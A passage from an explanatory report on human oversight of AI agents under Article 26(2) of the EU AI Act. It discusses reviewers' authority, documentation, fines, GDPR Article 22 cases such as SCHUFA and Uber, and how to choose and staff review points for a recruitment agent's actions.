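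Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body investigating discrimination in hiring, can also obtain documents. Under the July 2026 wording of Article 77, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must request the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. They keep any powers they have under other laws to approach a company directly.

Where the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider in place of a national authority, its powers reach a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. Most enterprises that buy an agent will therefore never deal with the AI Office. Under new Article 75a, it can make a simple request, which a company may decline but must not answer misleadingly, or issue a decision, which the company must obey. It can also order a company to retain documents. During an inspection,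 its officials can ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers, so they could ask a reviewer whether she is allowed to stop the agent. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to the further rules the Commission has drafted on these proceedings.

### How much detail the law requires

Suppose the authority asks the employer to show that its reviewers have the authority that Article 26(2) requires, and the employer sends an organisation chart that lists them as "senior recruiters". The chart shows their place in the hierarchy, but not whether a senior recruiter may put an applicant back on the shortlist against the hiring manager's wishes, or halt 2,400 rejections on a Friday evening without first phoning anyone. Another company could give the same title to people who have neither power. To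 answer the request, the employer needs a record detailed enough to show which decisions each reviewer may make.

The wording of Article 26(2) gives this argument some support. Deployers must "assign" oversight to "natural persons", so somebody has to be able to identify the people assigned, and pointing to the personnel department is not enough.

There are good textual arguments against a duty to keep a register. The legislature wrote documentation duties expressly where it wanted them. Providers must put their accountability framework in writing, and the certification bodies that assess some high-risk systems must "document and implement a structure and procedures to safeguard impartiality" (Article 31(6)). Article 26 itself requires police forces to document each use of certain biometric systems in the relevant file. Article 26(2) contains no such duty, and Article 26(3) expressly protects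 the deployer's freedom to organise its staff.

The AI Act has no general clause for deployers equivalent to Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which makes an organisation responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. An employer whose agent handles personal data is still subject to Article 5(2), but that provision concerns data protection and does not turn Article 26(2) of the AI Act into a documentation duty.

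Measure 8.1 of the code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires model providers to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Providers must describe the allocation in their written safety frameworks. This comparison carries less weight than those within the Act, because the code is a separate instrument for a different group of companies, but it shows that a requirement to write down who is responsible for what is easy to draft.

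The text supports the narrower conclusion that a deployer must give its reviewers real authority but may prove it by any suitable means. Lacking a register is not in itself a breach. A regulator that wants to impose a fine has to establish that the reviewers lacked authority, and a missing document does not establish that. But a deployer still needs some evidence in practice. If its reviewers tell an inspector that they always ask a manager first, and the deployer has nothing that contradicts them, the inspector will probably believe them.

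Some of the best evidence of a reviewer's authority comes from software permissions and logs. Permissions can show that a recruiter's account can restore a candidate. A year of logs in which recruiters overrode the agent without asking anyone is more convincing than a signed form from a company where nobody has ever overridden it. But logs cannot prove a power that nobody has used. A well-run agent may go years without an emergency stop, and a written grant of authority is then the main evidence, apart from a drill, that the reviewer was free to order one. A company that wants to keep its paperwork short should therefore document authority over rare and drastic decisions first.

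The right amount of detail also depends on how authority is divided. If the owner of a small firm reviews everything and can stop anything, one dated sentence is enough. But if a lender lets junior officers approve loans up to a certain amount and senior officers approve larger ones, it has to record those limits, or it cannot show who had authority over a given loan. Neither firm has to follow a prescribed format.

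### The Spanish guide and its 32 documents

Official guidance goes further than the Act. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to Article 14, revised on 10 December 2025. The guide is based on a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with officials and advisers. It is not legally binding, and AESIA describes it as practical help until harmonised standards are available. The agency planned to update it once the EU had approved its amendment to the Act.

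The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that a company can produce on human oversight. AESIA assigns 20 of them to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both. Sixteen of the documents form eight pairs, each on a subject such as data, logging or cybersecurity. In each pair, the deployer writes down what the system must support, and the provider writes manuals that explain how it does so. Another eight documents are manuals for the monitoring interface.

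The items that bear most directly on a deployer's reviewers come near the end:

| No. | Who writes it | Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 | Deployer | The governance model that applies while the system is in use |
| 27 | Provider and deployer | The governance model with the special rule for biometric identification |
| 29 | Deployer | An explanation of the system's level of autonomy: whether a person intervenes in every action or checks afterwards |
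| 30 | Deployer | The governance procedure for that level of autonomy |

AESIA defines a governance model as an organisational structure that brings together business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, along with procedures, risk management, and training that ends with a test. In one of its worked examples, an insulin pump proposes doses, and the procedures include having a doctor validate each dose before the patient receives it. In another, a public official examines applications for family aid one at a time and sets the final amount. Both examples connect a decision to the role that makes it, which is the core of an authority record. But none of the 32 items is a list of reviewers and their powers. The most natural place for a company following the guide to put one is document 30.

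The list is a poor checklist for a company that buys a finished agent, because AESIA assumes that the provider designs the system to the deployer's requirements, as it might for a ministry that commissions software to award family aid. An employer that subscribes to a recruitment agent has no reason to write eight requirements documents, and Article 26 does not require them. AESIA says only that the list "may help to generate the minimum documentation required".

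AESIA states clearly in its guide that deployers must carry out the oversight measures that the provider leaves to them. On this disputed point, it agrees with the stricter reading of Article 26 and disagrees with Gardhouse and colleagues. This is one agency's non-binding view, but a deployer in Spain would be unwise to ignore it.

### The draft standards

European standards bodies are drafting a standard specifically on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. DIN's public contents page for the draft lists clauses on oversight assignments, deployer measures and documentation. The headings don't show what the clauses require, so a company that wants to prepare for them has to buy the draft, which costs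 from €105.20.

DIN says the document provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector, and is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its main audience is therefore providers, including enterprises that build agents for their own use, rather than companies that only buy them. Some clauses also concern what deployers do.

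The standard's part numbers can be misleading. AESIA and VDE both call prEN 18229-1 the coming standard on human oversight, because Part 1 was then due to cover logging, transparency and oversight together. In March 2026, Part 3 was titled "Transparency and human oversight", according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards institute. The August draft covers only oversight.

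As of early December 2026, prEN 18229-3 is still a draft, and following it creates no presumption of compliance until the standard is final and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, the benefit for deployers is doubtful, because Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. A sentence the EU added to Article 40(2) in July 2026 mentions a presumption for both groups of rules, but only in connection with standards for products also subject to other EU product law. A deployer that follows every clause on deployer measures may therefore still have to prove that it complies with Article 26(2).

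The related draft standard prEN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system and matters less for reviewers. The standards blogger adamleonsmith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft covers an accountability framework for management and staff, in line with Article 17, and must align with the standards on human oversight. According to CEN's December 2025 catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*, the draft has annexes that relate it to the management standards ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI. A provider already certified under either could use those annexes to see what it still lacks.

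The other draft, ISO/IEC 42105, is international guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) dates the draft to November 2025 and the end of its enquiry to 16 February 2026. Such guidance creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the European bodies adopt it as a European standard and the Commission cites it. An enterprise with offices outside Europe may still find it useful as a common vocabulary.

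### Fines

A deployer can be fined for breaching Article 26 if its reviewers lacked the authority they needed or if it ignored the provider's instructions, but the Act sets no separate fine for failing to keep an authority record. Under Article 99(4), the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million. The same limits apply to a provider that fails to produce adequate technical documentation, instructions or a quality management system.

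For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The European Union extended this rule to small mid-caps in July 2026. A company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million now faces at most €3 million, down from €15 million. When authorities set the amount, they must take into account the technical and organisational measures the company had in place, so a sound record can reduce a fine even though the Act doesn't require companies to keep such a record.

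Article 27 is not among the duties listed in Article 99(4), so a deployer that skips its fundamental rights impact assessment faces whatever penalty its member state has laid down. Each member state also decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The AI Office is not bound by that list and, under new Article 75c, can fine a company within its remit for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, up to the limits in Article 99(4). It can also impose periodic payments on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores a binding request for information.

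A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a further fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover under Article 99(5), so an inaccurate record of what reviewers may decide is more dangerous than a missing one. If an employer records that recruiters can stop the agent, but the software does not carry out their command or their manager has told them never to use it, the employer has breached Article 26(2) and may also have misled the authority by handing over the record.

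## What makes a reviewer's authority real

Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not define reviewers' authority, and the nearest developed test comes from data protection law. Since 2018, regulators and courts applying the GDPR have had to judge whether a person really made a decision or only approved one that software had already made.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. People don't have to invoke this right, because the EU Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Bristows' note *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* A company may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises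 it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention.

Under joint guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the prohibition on "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer who does nothing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the main passage. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count. The UK's regulator, the ICO, applies a similar test outside EU law, requiring that a person be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect.

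Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an employer that uses a recruitment agent cannot wait until December 2027. If the agent sends 2,400 rejections a month by itself, each is very likely a solely automated decision with a significant effect, and the employer needs one of Article 22's exceptions. If recruiters approve the rejections first, the employer must be able to show that their approval is more than a formality.

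On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026, although both are called a Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, it would replace the individual right with conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a company may decide by software alone even where a person could have decided. It was still a proposal in August 2026. If it becomes law, some companies will find it easier to do without a reviewer, but those that claim to have one will still need to show that the reviewer matters. Article 14 of the AI Act will require oversight of high-risk systems in any case.

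### SCHUFA: a score that banks nearly always follow

The first Article 22 case to reach the EU Court of Justice, C-634/21, concerned a credit score. A German bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, because of her score from the credit reference agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to erase data about her and then brought a claim against it, according to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case*. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court rejected this argument in December 2023, the National Law Review reports. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. The Court left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

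Verfassungsblog (2023) traces the result to the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned that if the score did not count as a decision, applicants would lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

The outcome depended on how the bank's staff normally used the score, not on whether they were allowed to lend to somebody with a low one. The case involved two separate companies, but the same reasoning probably applies within a single company. If recruiters reject everyone below a certain place in the agent's ranking, the employer will struggle to show that the recruiters make the decisions, even if their job descriptions allow them to depart from the ranking.

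Frequent agreement with a system does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping its outputs, since a good system is usually right. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its assessments in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect well-founded trust or a lack of independent judgement, and finding out which requires examining individual cases.

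### Uber and Ola: reviews that the company could not prove

The Amsterdam courts had to decide whether Uber's reviewers had done any real reviewing. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers demanded information about how it had decided. Uber replied that software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention.

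The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, Uber did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. The closing paragraph of WageIndicator's summary says that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, but this contradicts both Eurofound's account and the rest of the summary, and appears to be a mistake.

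The immediate breach was of Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to information about automated decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused requests from three of the four drivers. The fourth driver had not sufficiently shown that the refusal was wrong.

The two courts seem to have differed mainly over proof. The district court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, whereas the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the team had followed it. An authority record is also a description, so an employer that relies on one should expect to be asked for evidence that its reviewers work as the record describes.

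On the same day, the Court of Appeal ruled on requests from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, they wanted to know about Ola's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that the court largely sided with the drivers. Across the two companies' cases, it treated ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions. An enterprise should therefore look beyond its agent's final output, because an earlier step, such as a score that determines who gets an interview, may also be a decision under Article 22.

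Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR can be expensive. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform drivers adequately about them. Uber has appealed. CNIL, the French authority that received the drivers' complaint, reports in its announcement *Automated decisions* (2026) that the case concerned temporary blocks for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention, so its decision does not settle how much review would have been enough.

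### Why reviewers may not use the power they have

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already published a consultation draft in March 2025 on what it expects of reviewers. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) separates formal permission to overrule an algorithm from the ability to do so in practice. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automated warning that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the warning concerns the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. The employer could truthfully say that the manager is allowed to correct the mistake, even though the manager has not been shown how.

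Poland's public employment services had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but the EDPS lists heavy workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidelines among the reasons they could not do so effectively. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

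Record-keeping made advisers even more reluctant to override the algorithm. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely went against the algorithm. This is a problem for employers that want to use logged overrides as evidence of reviewers' authority. One solution is to log approvals in as much detail as overrides and ask reviewers to explain a sample of both, so that agreeing with the agent is no longer a way to avoid questions.

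The Dutch authority accepts that an organisation must assess the quality of reviewers' work, but says that it should not punish them for a mistake. The authority adopted the final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists genuine authority to override, manageable workloads, documented policies and monitoring of override rates among its contents.

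### What a document can establish

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS builds on this account but calls self-control "agency", and stresses that reviewers must not fear consequences from their employer for overriding the system.

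Documentation helps most with the first two conditions. It can authorize a recruiter to restore a rejected candidate, though the recruiter can only do so if the software carries out the command. It can also specify reviewers' training and what the review screen shows them, and an inspector can check both.

Self-control here means the ability to act on one's own judgement. A document can support self-control by limiting the number of cases per day and protecting reviewers who disagree with the agent, but it cannot ensure that a recruiter is still paying attention by the two-hundredth application.

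Fitting intentions are the hardest to establish on paper. An accurate list of staff powers would not have revealed the problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. By the EDPS's account, they had the theoretical power and understanding to overrule the system, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

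An employer can at least avoid giving reviewers reasons to neglect their role. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. Employers can therefore help by stating that the reviewer's task is to protect applicants and by leaving processing speed out of the reviewer's performance appraisal.

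### A checklist for real authority

The cases, the regulators' papers and the four conditions suggest five questions. No authority has adopted them as the test for Article 26(2), so they are good practice rather than law. The examples again use the recruitment agent.

| Question | Evidence of real authority | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Power:** can the reviewer change the outcome? | The recruiter can hold a rejection or restore a candidate, and the agent acts accordingly | The recruiter can only add a comment |
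| **Knowledge:** does the reviewer understand the work and the system? | The recruiter could screen applications without the agent and knows its common mistakes | The recruiter assumes that the agent knows better |
| **Information:** can the reviewer see what this case requires? | The screen shows the CV and the reasons for the ranking, and the recruiter can ask for missing facts | The screen shows only a score |
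| **Time:** can the reviewer examine the case properly? | The employer has timed real reviews and set the caseload to match | A daily quota leaves a few seconds per case |
| **Freedom from penalty:** can the reviewer disagree safely? | Recruiters override the agent without harm to their appraisals | Only overrides require an explanation |

A reviewer needs all five, because even an expert with plenty of time has no authority if the software doesn't act on her decisions. The question about time is often the easiest to check. If each of the 2,400 monthly rejections takes five minutes to review, the work takes 200 hours, which is more than a full-time recruiter works in a month. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision.

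An employer whose system processes personal data can compare these questions with those in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026).

### When disagreement needs a manager's consent

Suppose recruiters can approve the agent's rejections on their own but need the hiring manager's consent to put a candidate back on the shortlist. They then lack the power to overturn a rejection, however much knowledge, information and time they have.

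The manager does have that power, so the employer could assign oversight to the manager instead, but the manager must also meet the other requirements. A manager who reads a recruiter's two-line request without opening the CV lacks information. If the agent sends the rejection on Tuesday and the manager replies on Thursday, the consent comes too late to prevent it.

The employer's rule also makes it easier to agree with the agent than to disagree. Approval takes one click, while disagreement requires a request, a wait and an explanation to someone more senior, which makes mistakes harder to correct. The procedure that Uber described to the Amsterdam courts would instead have made the harmful step harder, because two employees had to agree before the company deactivated a driver.

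A second signature can still be useful. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks critical decisions. A lender may reasonably want a senior officer to agree before a junior one approves a large loan that the agent has refused. The junior officer should be able to hold the refusal without asking anyone, so that the applicant receives no decision until the senior officer has read the file and decided. The two officers share the authority, and the record should name both roles and state what each may do.

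If logs show that managers read the files and answer before anything goes out, the employer can reasonably argue that the arrangement works, provided it also names the managers as reviewers. But no reviewer should need consent to stop an agent in an emergency, because the agent may keep causing harm while the reviewer waits.

### Where the comparison with Article 22 ends

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens refers to Article 14 of the AI Act to explain what human involvement is for, which gives some official support for reading the GDPR and the AI Act together. But no court has applied the GDPR's Article 22 test to Article 26(2) of the AI Act, and the two laws work differently. If a reviewer has no real influence, the GDPR treats the decision as solely automated, which may still be lawful if, for example, the person explicitly consented. The AI Act has no such exception, so a high-risk recruitment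 agent needs effective oversight even if every applicant has agreed to an automated decision.

Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to an agent that stops a lift when a sensor reports a fault. Article 14 can apply, because it also covers risks to health and safety.

Even when a system does make decisions about individuals, reviewing those decisions one at a time may not reveal a fault in the whole system. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Reviewers with full authority over individual grades could have corrected the ones they saw, but the formula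 would have kept producing the same errors.

A recruiter can likewise restore every wrongly rejected candidate she comes across without noticing that the agent rejects older applicants more often. To find and stop that kind of fault, the employer also needs someone who sees the results for all 3,000 applicants and has the power to suspend the agent.

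## Choosing which agent actions a person reviews, and when

A recruiter with the power, knowledge and time to correct the agent still cannot stop a rejection the agent has already sent. Whoever sets up the oversight therefore has to decide at which points in the agent's work a person steps in. This report calls these "review points".

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to match the risks but does not specify when a person must review an action. Article 14(4)(d) lets reviewers "reverse" an output, which makes sense only if they see some outputs that have already taken effect. The Act therefore does not require a person to approve every action in advance, and an employer can choose different review points for different actions. The employer can be stricter than the provider's instructions but not more lenient, because Article 26(1) obliges it to follow them.

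### The action inventory

Choosing which actions a person reviews starts with a list of everything the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues regard a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's most basic compliance task. Most agents have much the same design, a language model that calls other software, so differences in risk come mainly from the field they work in, the kinds of action they take and whose rights those actions affect. The Act doesn't require a deployer to compile such a list, but a deployer without one will find it hard to explain why its oversight matches the risks.

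Their entry for recruitment agents covers screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews, drafting rejection emails and holding first interviews by chat. The employer's agent in this report's example sends rejection emails instead of drafting them, so they go out without a person acting first. Each entry in the inventory therefore needs a verb that states exactly what the agent does.

The list should cover what the agent's accounts permit, not only what its instructions tell it to do. If the agent logs in to the applicant database with an account that can delete files, then "delete an applicant's file" belongs on the list, even if nobody has asked for it. If the agent has a tool that runs any code it writes, no list can cover everything that code might do. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's draft cybersecurity standard includes this as a risk. A recruitment agent has little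 need for such a tool, so the employer can remove it.

For each action, the employer then records whom an error would harm, how badly, whether anyone can undo it, and how long a person has to react.

| Action | Whom an error harms, and how badly | Can the employer undo it? | Time to react |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank the applicants | A qualified applicant drops out of consideration | Yes, until someone acts on the ranking | Until the first email goes out |
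| Book an interview | The applicant and the interviewer usually lose an hour | Yes, by cancelling | Usually several days |
| Send a rejection | The applicant may lose a job | Partly: the employer can reopen the application while the post is vacant | None before the email arrives, then days or weeks until someone else gets the job |
| Delete an applicant's file | The applicant loses the application, and the employer loses its evidence if there is a complaint | Only from a backup | Until the backup expires |

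Whether an action is reversible depends on the situation of the person it affects. A recruiter can restore a candidate in the database at any time, but this doesn't help the candidate once someone else has signed the contract.

Reaction time is the time between a fault becoming visible and the fault doing harm. According to the contents page published by DIN, the draft standard prEN 18229-3 has a clause called "Reaction timeframe", which comes after the identification of risk scenarios and before the selection of measures. This order is sensible because a measure that takes a day can't prevent harm that occurs within an hour.

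The employer should compare the reaction time with how long its staff take to respond, including the time before anyone notices the warning. If a warning arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the response takes 63 hours, even if the recruiter then fixes the fault in two minutes.

### Four kinds of review point

When an action needs prior approval, the agent proposes it and waits for a person to decide. Only this arrangement has a person look at every case before it can do harm, so it suits actions that are serious, hard to undo and not urgent. It takes the most labour and slows the agent to the reviewer's pace. Reviewers who approve hundreds of similar cases may also stop reading them.

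Continuous monitoring means a person watches the agent while it works and steps in when something looks wrong. It works best where problems build up slowly and visibly. Nobody can follow every step of a fast agent, but a recruiter can watch totals, such as the number of rejections for each vacancy. However, the person monitoring usually has nothing to do, so their attention fades.

With an alert, software monitors the agent and notifies a person when it detects a condition that somebody has defined. The employer's agent normally rejects 80% of applicants, so the employer might ask for an alert if the figure for any vacancy reaches 95%. Alerts take little staff time, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought of. If the agent rejects the usual 80% but picks the wrong people, no alert goes off. If the threshold is too sensitive, recruiters who get twenty false alarms a day will start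 to ignore them.

Review afterwards means checking completed actions, either all of them or a sample. It is enough for errors that are minor or easy to undo, such as a badly timed interview, but it comes too late for a serious error that cannot be undone. It is also a good way to find faults that show up only across many cases, such as a tendency to reject older applicants.

An employer can combine these types of review. Recruiters could approve each rejection, receive an alert when the rejection rate jumps, and check interview bookings weekly. A manager could look at the results for all 3,000 applicants once a month.

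### The Spanish advice and the draft standard

The Spanish agency AESIA prefers approval in advance. Its guide starts from the principle of "human in command", under which a person always has ultimate responsibility for the system and its critical decisions. The deployer then chooses the system's level of autonomy. A "human in the loop" validates each action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" checks actions afterwards and can reverse them. Other writers often use "on the loop" for live monitoring, so a contract that uses the phrase should define it.

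For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It is wary of reviewing actions afterwards because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. In the same passage, AESIA concedes that a person often cannot intervene in every action when the volume is high, but does not explain what a deployer should do then.

In the guide's family aid and insulin pump examples, the system waits for a person to decide, so this difficulty does not arise. The guide has no example of a system that cannot wait, such as a pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes.

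At either level, AESIA wants the system to log both the action it proposed or took and the responsible person's final action. If the log shows "reject" from the agent and "shortlist" from the recruiter, the employer can later see what the review changed.

The European draft instead has three categories of oversight measure, according to the contents page from DIN: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Approval in advance is not a separate category. The nearest equivalent is a clause in the part on remote biometric identification, called "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". For these systems, the two-person rule in Article 14(5) already requires approval in advance. Another clause concerns the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which suggests that the drafters expect some high-risk systems to act too fast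 for anyone to step in.

These two documents, neither of which is binding, conflict less than they seem to. The draft standard has to work for every high-risk system, including a safety component that stops a lift, where waiting for approval would be dangerous. AESIA's examples are systems that can wait. AESIA also recommends one arrangement over another, while the draft standard's headings only sort the measures into categories.

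The Spanish advice is the better guide for the recruitment agent, because a rejection can wait two days with almost no harm to anyone. Article 22 of the GDPR also supports reviewing a rejection before it goes out, because a recruiter who first sees it a week later had no part in the decision.

AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of oversight and expects the provider to build the mechanisms for it. An employer therefore has to check, before buying an agent, that it can hold an action for review. If it cannot, the employer can only review actions afterwards, even if its policy requires review beforehand.

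### When the agent acts faster than a person

The number of mistakes an agent can make before someone stops it depends on its speed and on how long people take to respond. If the recruitment agent can send all 2,400 rejections in ten minutes, and a recruiter needs half an hour to notice a fault and halt the agent, every email will have gone out by then. The employer can reduce this risk by delaying the action, batching it, limiting it or removing it from the agent.

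**Delay.** The agent holds each rejection for 48 hours before sending it. This helps only if somebody looks at the rejection during that time, so the employer must decide what happens when the 48 hours end. If the agent then sends the email, it treats an unread rejection as approved, and in a busy week most may go unread. For rejections, it is safer to wait until a recruiter has decided.

In **batch review**, the agent collects its rejections and presents them once a day, about 120 at a time, sorted by vacancy. Recruiters can then compare the applicants for one job and notice when two similar CVs get different results. The employer should leave out any button that approves the whole batch, since it would let a recruiter confirm all the rejections without reviewing each one.

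**Limit.** If the agent may send no more than 20 rejections an hour, at most ten go out in the half hour before the recruiter halts it. It can still send all 2,400 in five days of continuous running. A ceiling on the amount of each payment works the same way for a finance agent. The limit has to be in software that the agent cannot change, because the model may not follow an instruction to send no more than 20 an hour. Nannini and colleagues likewise want the provider to restrict privileges outside the language model.

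An organisation can **remove** the agent's ability to take an action. For example, the agent writes a job applicant's rejection, and a recruiter sends it from an account the agent cannot use. Removal is usually the best choice for rare and drastic actions, such as deleting files, because giving the agent that power adds little.

Some actions protect people and must happen at once. An agent that detects a fault in a lift should stop the lift without asking, but the employer can require a person to restart it. A payment agent could likewise hold a suspicious transfer by itself and let a person decide whether to refuse it. But holding somebody's money can harm them. The Dutch fine against Uber covered temporary blocks on drivers' accounts as well as permanent ones, so a person should review a held transfer within hours.

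### Staffing the review of 2,400 rejections

Suppose the employer has timed its recruiters and found that a careful review takes six minutes. In that time, a recruiter opens the CV, compares it with the job's requirements, reads the agent's reasons and decides. Reviewing all 2,400 rejections takes 240 hours a month. A recruiter who spends six hours a day on reviews for 20 working days provides 120 hours, so the employer needs two recruiters, each deciding 60 cases a day.

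If one of the two reviewers goes on holiday for two weeks, 600 rejections pile up, so the employer should train at least one more person to step in.

Without the agent, recruiters could read all 3,000 applications at the same pace in 300 hours. Careful review takes 240 hours, so it saves only 60 hours of reading, although the agent still does the ranking and books the interviews. The employer will be tempted to speed up the reviews or check fewer cases. The table compares some options, assuming that 5% of the agent's rejections, or 120 a month, are wrong.

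| Arrangement | Hours a month | Rejections no one reviews | Wrong rejections no one sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every rejection, six minutes each | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Every rejection, 30 seconds each | 20 | 0 on paper | Unknown, up to 120 |
| Random 10% sample, six minutes each | 24 | 2,160 | About 108 |
| The 600 closest to the cut-off and 10% of the rest, six minutes each | 78 | 1,620 | About 36, if two-thirds of the errors are near the cut-off |
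| Every rejection, with one minute for 900 simple cases and six for the others | 165 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are a best case, because a reviewer can look at a wrong rejection and still approve it.

A recruiter who makes 2,400 approvals in 20 hours spends an average of 30 seconds on each, which is enough time to read a name and a score and click. If the employer's own logs show this pace, they suggest that no real review took place and would be evidence against the employer.

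A 10% sample is useful for estimating the agent's error rate. Recruiters who review 240 random rejections would expect to find about 12 wrong ones. The employer could then estimate a true error rate between 3% and 8.5%, or about 70 to 200 wrong rejections a month. That is precise enough to decide whether to keep using the agent, but it doesn't help the 108 or so people whose wrong rejections are outside the sample. The employer would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for the 2,160 rejections that no person influenced.

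Focusing on borderline cases makes better use of reviewers' time if that is where the errors are, but the employer has to check this. An agent that reads scanned CVs badly may rank a strong applicant at the bottom, far from the cut-off. If the employer knows about this weakness, it could send all scanned CVs to a person.

The option in the last row shortens the review only where the question is simple. Suppose 900 of the rejected applicants lack a licence that the law requires for the job. A recruiter can confirm this from each CV in a minute, so checking all 900 takes 15 hours. The other 1,500 rejections get six minutes each, which takes 150 hours. A person still checks the fact that decided each case, and the employer saves 75 hours compared with giving every rejection six minutes.

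Reviewers may take shortcuts if their caseload is too heavy. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost the work because they had used AI to do the grading. McClune attributes this to the volume of work. A single report about another kind of job is weak evidence about recruiters, but an employer that has 240 hours of reviewing and staff for only 100 gives its reviewers a reason to do the same. According to DIN, the risk management part of the draft standard has a clause on "overload and conflict", so providers may have to plan for overload when they design the system.

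### Chains of agents

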